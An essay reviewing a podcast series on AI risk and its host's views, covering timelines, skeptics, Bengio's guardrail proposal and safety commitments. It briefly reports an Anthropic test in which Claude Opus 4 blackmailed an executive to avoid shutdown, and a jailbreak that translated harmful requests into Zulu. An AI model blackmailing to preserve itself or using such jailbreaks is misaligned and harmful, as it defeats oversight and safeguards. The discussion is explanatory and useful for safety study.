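Whether AI would lower the total risk depends on how large each danger is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, with AI accounting for 1 in 10. That leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else, so on Ord's guesses even an AI that removed every other danger would add more risk than it took away. Hoffman puts the danger from AI much lower, which reverses the result. Even so, his argument supports building superintelligence someday but doesn't show a need to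 hurry. If the other dangers come to 7 points a century, waiting ten years adds less than one point of risk, and the wait would be worthwhile if safety work lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

He bases his case for speed on human nature instead. People never all agree to slow down, he says, and a call to stop would hold back only those who already care. But under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country eventually agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That agreement was easier to reach than one on superintelligence would be, because industry had substitutes for the chemicals and nobody has one for superintelligence.

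To show that brilliant people can be wrong, Hoffman also says that some Manhattan Project scientists feared an atomic bomb would break the Earth's crust. The fear was actually that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The doomers episode tells it that way and draws a different lesson, that the physicists took the worry seriously and did the calculation, whereas nobody yet knows how to do one for AI.

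Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, founded the effective accelerationism movement. He thinks pessimism is self-fulfilling and that frightened people hand their freedom to regulators. He accepts some safety research but trusts markets more. He expects people to have only a few ways to steer advanced AI, much as a central bank steers an economy with interest rates, and he doubts that they will keep control forever. Leahy could accept most of that forecast, but he concludes from it that people must not build advanced AI, while Verdon concludes that they must adapt to it.

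### Is AGI two or three years away?

In episode 1 of The Last Invention, Kevin Roose reports that people inside the AI industry expect AGI in two or three years, which from October 2025 means late 2027 or late 2028. Some insiders say much the same in public. In a clip from episode 8, one AI leader says the industry is running out of compelling reasons why AGI will not arrive in the next few years. But insiders also have careers, and often shares, that depend on such hopes.

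MacAskill, who does not work at a lab, gave a somewhat later date in episode 7, with a best guess of the early 2030s. He thought it more likely than not that very rapid progress would follow, though he was not very confident.

AI was already advancing quickly when the series came out. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 also supports the earlier dates. But success in mathematics does not show that AI can do every mental task. The insiders' deadline has not arrived, and their forecast may prove a few years early, though nothing in 2026 has refuted it.

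### The skeptics

The Last Invention's *The AI Skeptics* (2026) divides its subjects into three groups: people who think AI is a grift, people who think the industry is on the wrong technical path, and people who see AI as a normal technology.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, calls the AI industry a grift. *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, from Things I Know Nothing About, quotes him telling Mills, "We are at the limits of what these things can do." He gave no technical argument for this claim, and the later speed-up at Anthropic counts against it. When Mills cited OpenAI's private emails from 2017 as evidence that the founders meant what they said, Zitron insulted the founders and did not explain the emails. His business forecasts have also fared badly. In 2024 he called Meta a dying company, but its revenue rose 22 percent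 in 2025, to $201 billion, as Dan Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

Zitron makes a stronger case when he asks who profits. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he argues that customers see no real return and that subscription prices hide what the products cost to run. He adds that companies such as Uber are already pulling back. Even if he is right about the costs, that would not make the technology a con, because a product can lose money and still work.

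Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, cannot reach AGI without new ideas. He has a better case than Zitron, though recent progress has weakened it. Models now solve problems that many people thought were beyond them, but often with help from other software, such as programs that check proofs. Marcus has long called for combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. Models also still make things up. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...," found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

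The forecast by Narayanan, who teaches at Princeton, has held up best, partly because a single year cannot refute a prediction about decades. He expects AI to change society a great deal but slowly, because institutions take 50 or 60 years to absorb even transformative technologies. Kapoor, his co-author, compared AI to electricity and the internet in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. Their view is weakest on AI research itself. A hospital may take decades to reorganize around a new tool, but an AI company can adopt its own model the day it works, and the risk argument depends on fast adoption only within AI companies.

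### Later interviews and people off the map

The series added other voices after 2025. The columnist Ezra Klein discussed what government should do about AI. According to Longview's summary, Steve Bannon and his colleague Joe Allen called for breaking up big technology companies, forcing AI labs to be transparent and preserving state regulation.

The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), which Longview released on April 16, is an interview with a man accused of trying to kill Sam Altman. Longview's reporters found Daniel Moreno-Gama, then a 19-year-old community college student in Texas, on a chat server called Stop AI and interviewed him in January. He had mentioned "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" to a producer, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Police arrested Moreno-Gama on April 10, after someone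 threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported no injuries. He faces federal firearm and explosives charges, and San Francisco's district attorney charged him with two counts of attempted murder. On July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so the charges were still untested in court. Leahy and Soares had asked for laws and treaties that governments would enforce, and Yudkowsky has said since 2023 that he opposes violence by individuals. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* also rejected violence, but found Altman's call for calm hollow after his own decade of warnings.

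The three-camp map is useful for a newcomer, but many of the people on it fit two camps. The map combines how dangerous a person thinks AI is with what that person will do about it, and the first doesn't determine the second. Musk puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 percent but still builds AI. Boeree calls herself an accelerator of wisdom. Soares still considers himself a techno-optimist who makes an exception for superintelligence. Marcus, the skeptic, signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training stronger models.

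Kapoor's criticism is more fundamental, though he was not reviewing the podcast. He rejects both the utopian and the dystopian forecasts and warns against making policy from speculation. He would not have fit into any camp on the original map. Neither would people whose complaints are about present-day AI, such as the Kenyan data workers in Karen Hao's book or artists whose work was used as training data without their consent. The map also has no Chinese position. Guests in all three camps talk about what China might do, but none of the featured guests is a Chinese official or a researcher working in China.

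## What Warner himself says about AI risk and how to report it

Warner mostly asks the questions on the show, so his own views come mainly from a 96-minute interview with Geoff Nielson, the host of *Digital Disruption*, which Info-Tech Research Group released on January 12, 2026. Warner told Nielson that he could not subscribe to utopia or apocalypse. He is certain that AI will do some harm, does not expect it to end humanity, and thinks people still have time to limit it.

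### The "species-ist" quarrel

On October 27, 2025, while the original episodes were still coming out, Longview published Warner's essay "The 'Species-ist' Slur," subtitled "Are we building our own replacement?" The word comes from animal ethics. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for the habit of discounting a creature's interests merely because it is not human. In Silicon Valley, the word is better known as an insult that Google co-founder Larry Page used against Elon Musk.

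The argument between Musk and Page is usually set at Musk's 44th birthday party, a three-day event in Napa Valley in July 2015 where Page was a guest. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the party. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that Page accused Musk of preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future, and that Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in evolution. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

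Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The date matters because OpenAI opened in December 2015, and Musk now says the quarrel led to its founding. In April 2026, he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Page called him a specieist, Fortune (2026) reported. The later date fits that story better, though the two men may have argued more than once. Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way, since OpenAI's lawyer was telling the same jury that he had simply lost a power struggle.

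Page's charge of speciesism is weak. The case against speciesism depends on animals being able to suffer, and nobody has shown that a computer program can. Even if one could, giving its interests equal weight would not oblige people to let it replace them. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes two ways this replacement might happen. In the first, people upload their minds into computers. The article rejects this as incoherent because one self cannot be in France and China at once. In the second, people build independent AIs that take over from them. Only the second resembles anything companies are now building.

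Warner also explored the boundary between people and machines in "Wetwear," his April 2026 episode on living neurons. According to Longview, he and Mills discuss what the cells might feel. Warner visited Cortical Labs, a company that had taught neurons in a dish to play the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Their rallies grew longer, which the researchers explained by saying that neurons act to make their surroundings more predictable. The researchers' 2022 paper had the word "sentience" in its title, and other neuroscientists objected that adapting to a signal is not evidence of feeling.

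### Certain of harm, hopeful about survival

People in AI circles often ask one another for their "p(doom)," the probability they give to catastrophe. Warner told Nielson that his was one, but he meant only that some bad things are sure to happen. As a war reporter he had seen small conflicts grow into large ones, and he expects AI to find weak points of that kind. He called himself an optimist who does not "like to even consider" extinction. That describes his temperament but doesn't estimate the risk, and he gave no argument against any particular step in the doomers' case.

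As evidence that the danger has already arrived, Warner said that a hacker named Dawn Song had used existing models to find 20 zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the number is wrong. In the paper *CyberGym*, released in June 2025, she and her colleagues reported 15 zero-days, and a later version raised the total to more than 30. That August, Google announced that Big Sleep, its bug-hunting AI, had found 20 flaws, so Warner may have combined the two stories.

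He also exaggerated in saying that the AI became "a top level hacker" with a few smart prompts. Song's team put the models inside software that let them run code and try again. Even then, the best combination of model and software in the first release reproduced only about 12 percent of a large set of known flaws from written descriptions. But Warner was right that AI was getting better at hacking. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes..." that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. The same skill helps the people who repair software, but only if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

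Warner worries as much about fixing a model's dangerous capabilities as about finding them. If a model gives someone a recipe for anthrax, its developers can try to make it unlearn the recipe. But Warner, citing work from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said that the knowledge often remains and the model only stops showing it. Developers can instead train the model to leave out ingredients, but that puts falsehoods into a system that honest researchers also use. Warner overstated the problem when he added that nobody knows what a model can do until its release, since companies test their models beforehand, though the tests do miss things.

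Info-Tech Research Group titled the interview *AI's Most Dangerous Truth: We've Already Lost Control*, but Warner did not say that. When Nielson suggested that the cat was out of the bag, Warner answered that he didn't understand "why we can't put the cat back in the bag a little bit." He calls this his main beef with Yudkowsky and the other doomers. He thinks human institutions could write the right rules and keep new models in a sandbox, a closed testing environment, until they are ready.

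The disagreement between Warner and the doomers is narrower than he makes it sound, because they also want governments to act, by treaty. They doubt that any sandbox could contain a superintelligence, and Warner partly agrees. Later in the interview he said it isn't clear that any regulation exists that such a machine couldn't outwit. His faith in institutions makes sense for weaker models, which is a reason to write the rules early.

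### The alien and the intern

Warner also agrees with Yudkowsky that AI is best thought of as alien. Humans write science fiction for other humans, so even its villains want something recognizable, such as power. A superintelligence might want something that makes no sense to anyone and wreck the world while pursuing it. In Warner's paraphrase, things would go wrong in ways that are "complicated and weird."

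Warner draws practical advice from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. AI models managed the email of an invented company, and the emails showed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of the runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not predict what happens in an ordinary office. Warner told listeners not to conclude that models have evil intentions. He wanted them to think harder about giving a machine both their confidential files and the power to act on its own.

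He finds the human comparison hard to give up, though. In the same interview he compares AI to a brilliant intern whom no sensible boss would leave in charge, and later to an intern maneuvering for a promotion. A better metaphor came from a French philosopher who was making a comic book about AI for children. United Nations rules did not allow her to draw AI as a person, so she drew YouTube's recommendation algorithm as a place that the reader walks through. Warner likes this metaphor because people already know that manners differ from place to place, and that they behave differently on social media than at dinner.

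The wrong metaphor can also mislead chief executives. Warner repeats Geoffrey Hinton's observation that they are used to employing people smarter than themselves. They can therefore imagine a superintelligence as one more gifted employee who will do what the boss wants.

### Amodei's hope and Bengio's alternative

Warner first heard of "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, from humanitarian friends in places such as Nairobi and Ukraine. Many had left aid organizations in disappointment and started companies they hoped would do more good. Warner said the essay blew them away because the people they work with have terrible jobs or none, and do not worry about AI taking a good one. Amodei argues that people need something to fight for, because fear is not enough to motivate them. He offers the prospect of a "compressed 21st century," in which powerful AI brings a hundred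 years of progress in five or ten.

Warner applied this to all of science, but Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress is for biology and medicine. Poverty is the part of the essay that matters most to Warner's friends, and it is among the parts Amodei is openly least sure about, because intelligence does not fix corruption and weak institutions the way it might cure a disease.

One of Warner's own examples of what AI can offer has a similar problem. He described a paralyzed man who drove a Formula One car using a headset that read his brain signals. That drive took place in 2017, years before ChatGPT, and is not evidence that anyone needs to hurry toward superintelligence.

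Nielson asked whether the utopian talk was just a way to raise money. Warner admitted that every technology journalist he knows has been misled by hype about things like Google Glass or the metaverse. But he pointed out that Hinton gave up a highly paid job at Google to warn people. That answers the charge that the fear is all marketing, but not the question of how far to believe the companies' promises.

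He seems most interested in Yoshua Bengio's idea of a Scientist AI. Warner spoke as though it already existed, but it is a research program, for which Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. One use would be as a guardrail for agents, the systems that most companies are building to pursue goals by taking actions. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

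The estimate would take account of several theories about how the world works:

chance of harm = sum over all theories of (chance the theory is true × chance of harm if it is)

Suppose the most likely theory has a 90 percent chance of being true, and under it the action has a 1 percent chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a 10 percent chance of being true, and under it the chance of harm is 30 percent. The total chance of harm is 0.9 plus 3, or 3.9 percent. With a limit of 2 percent, Bengio's system would block the action, while a system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 percent and allow it.

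This is a sensible way to make a machine cautious, but it fails if none of the theories includes the real danger. A predictor without goals is also easy to misuse, because a person could ask it which plan would work best and then carry it out. The approach also requires companies to accept the predictor's vetoes. Warner concedes that the industry is moving in a different direction, and he mainly wants people to know that building agents is a choice.

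### The chess argument

Warner advises businesses to use AI to make employees more capable instead of replacing them. He gives the example of chess, where he says a person with a chess computer, even a slightly dumber one, can beat any person or computer. He expects the same to hold for AI in general "for a while."

This was true once. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters had computers too. But the programs have since become much stronger. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect this share of the points:

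1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The best chess programs are rated roughly 700 points above the best human, who could expect to score less than 2 percent against them. Someone working with such a program will usually make its move worse by overruling it, and adds nothing if they never do. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all top games now end in draws. A person using a weaker program should expect to lose to a stronger program.

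Outside chess, the results are mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pairing helped where the person was better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, Warner's advice gets weaker as the models improve. There are other reasons to keep people in charge that don't depend on better performance, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

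### Promises, rivals and parties

Warner wants more detail from AI companies. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define the risks they would find intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. He remembers 15 companies, but the first list had 16. He gives them credit for the promise, because carmakers fought over seat belts for years while people died. But he thinks the documents that followed, which he puts at about a thousand words each, were too thin. He would like five or ten thousand words on what a company must see in training and before release.

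Some companies had already gone that far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks were each about twenty pages long in 2025. The bigger weakness is that the promises were voluntary, and a longer document would not make them enforceable. Nielson raised this problem when he asked what would happen if Sam Altman publicly agreed to a limit and then told his team to ignore it. Warner granted the point but proposed no way to enforce the promises.

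He also thinks the United States and China have a reason to make a deal, since neither wants the other to get superintelligence first. Rivals have made deals over nuclear weapons. But he said diplomacy is out of fashion and both governments put winning ahead of safety. In his account, China began to take AI seriously when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Chinese national champion at Go in 2016. In fact, AlphaGo's 2016 match was against Lee Sedol, a South Korean, and it beat China's Ke Jie in 2017.

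A safety researcher told Warner that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would do things in English that it refused to do in Chinese. He concluded that Chinese testing is mostly about political control. That may be true, but the language gap alone doesn't prove it. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer most of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, and no one attributes that gap to politics. Some people in China also care about wider safety, since the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments.

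Warner fears that AI will become a partisan issue in the United States. In the interview he said there was no clear Democratic or Republican position yet, and that if one formed, "the alien definitely wins," because polarization prevents any discussion of complicated things. His description has held up fairly well, since politicians so far disagree about AI within their parties as much as between them. President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, while Steve Bannon, an ally on most subjects, wanted the states to keep their powers. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view.

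### How to warn people

Warner says his mission in the series was to work out what someone who is neither an engineer nor a lawmaker can do besides watch. He thinks doing nothing about this much risk is unacceptable, but panic seems premature to him. He suggests that users can report strange behavior by chatbots, which gives them a small part in AI safety that they never had in nuclear safety. He also suggests that schools, universities and parents can plan for a world in which AI does most of the work, since they will have lost only some time if nothing changes in twenty years.

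Warner sees the scouts struggling with the same problem. They can't tell people that AI is wonderful or that it is horrible, so they have no clear message. Warner's own view is closest to theirs, and he has the same trouble. A reviewer told him that the series had to get a mixed review because it was frightening. He replied that this was no reason not to listen, but he accepted the point. He compares the task to that of the biblical prophets, who had to warn people without making them "unhelpfully anxious."

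Nielson thought this too gentle. He said that scaring people is almost a journalist's responsibility when the facts are alarming, and that too much of the media tells people what they want to hear. Warner answered that frightened listeners feel small instead of empowered, though he admitted that a reporter can take this too far. Research on public warnings gives each of them some support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally change what people think and do, and work better when they also tell people that they can act. But many of those messages were about health, where people often have a clear step to take, such as quitting smoking. Reporting an odd chatbot is a poor substitute for such a step, and a listener afraid of superintelligence has no equally obvious one to take.

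Warner draws one argument from the wars he covered in Ukraine, Afghanistan and South Sudan. People told him that they had known war was coming but had not imagined what it would feel like to be themselves once it came. They would point to a bombed-out building where they had been planning a daughter's wedding, still annoyed about the money they had spent on the invitations. He tells the story to get listeners to imagine a changed world, good or bad. The story also counts against his own optimism. He says he cannot subscribe to apocalypse and wonders whether that is a failure of imagination, which is what the people he met in those wars described.
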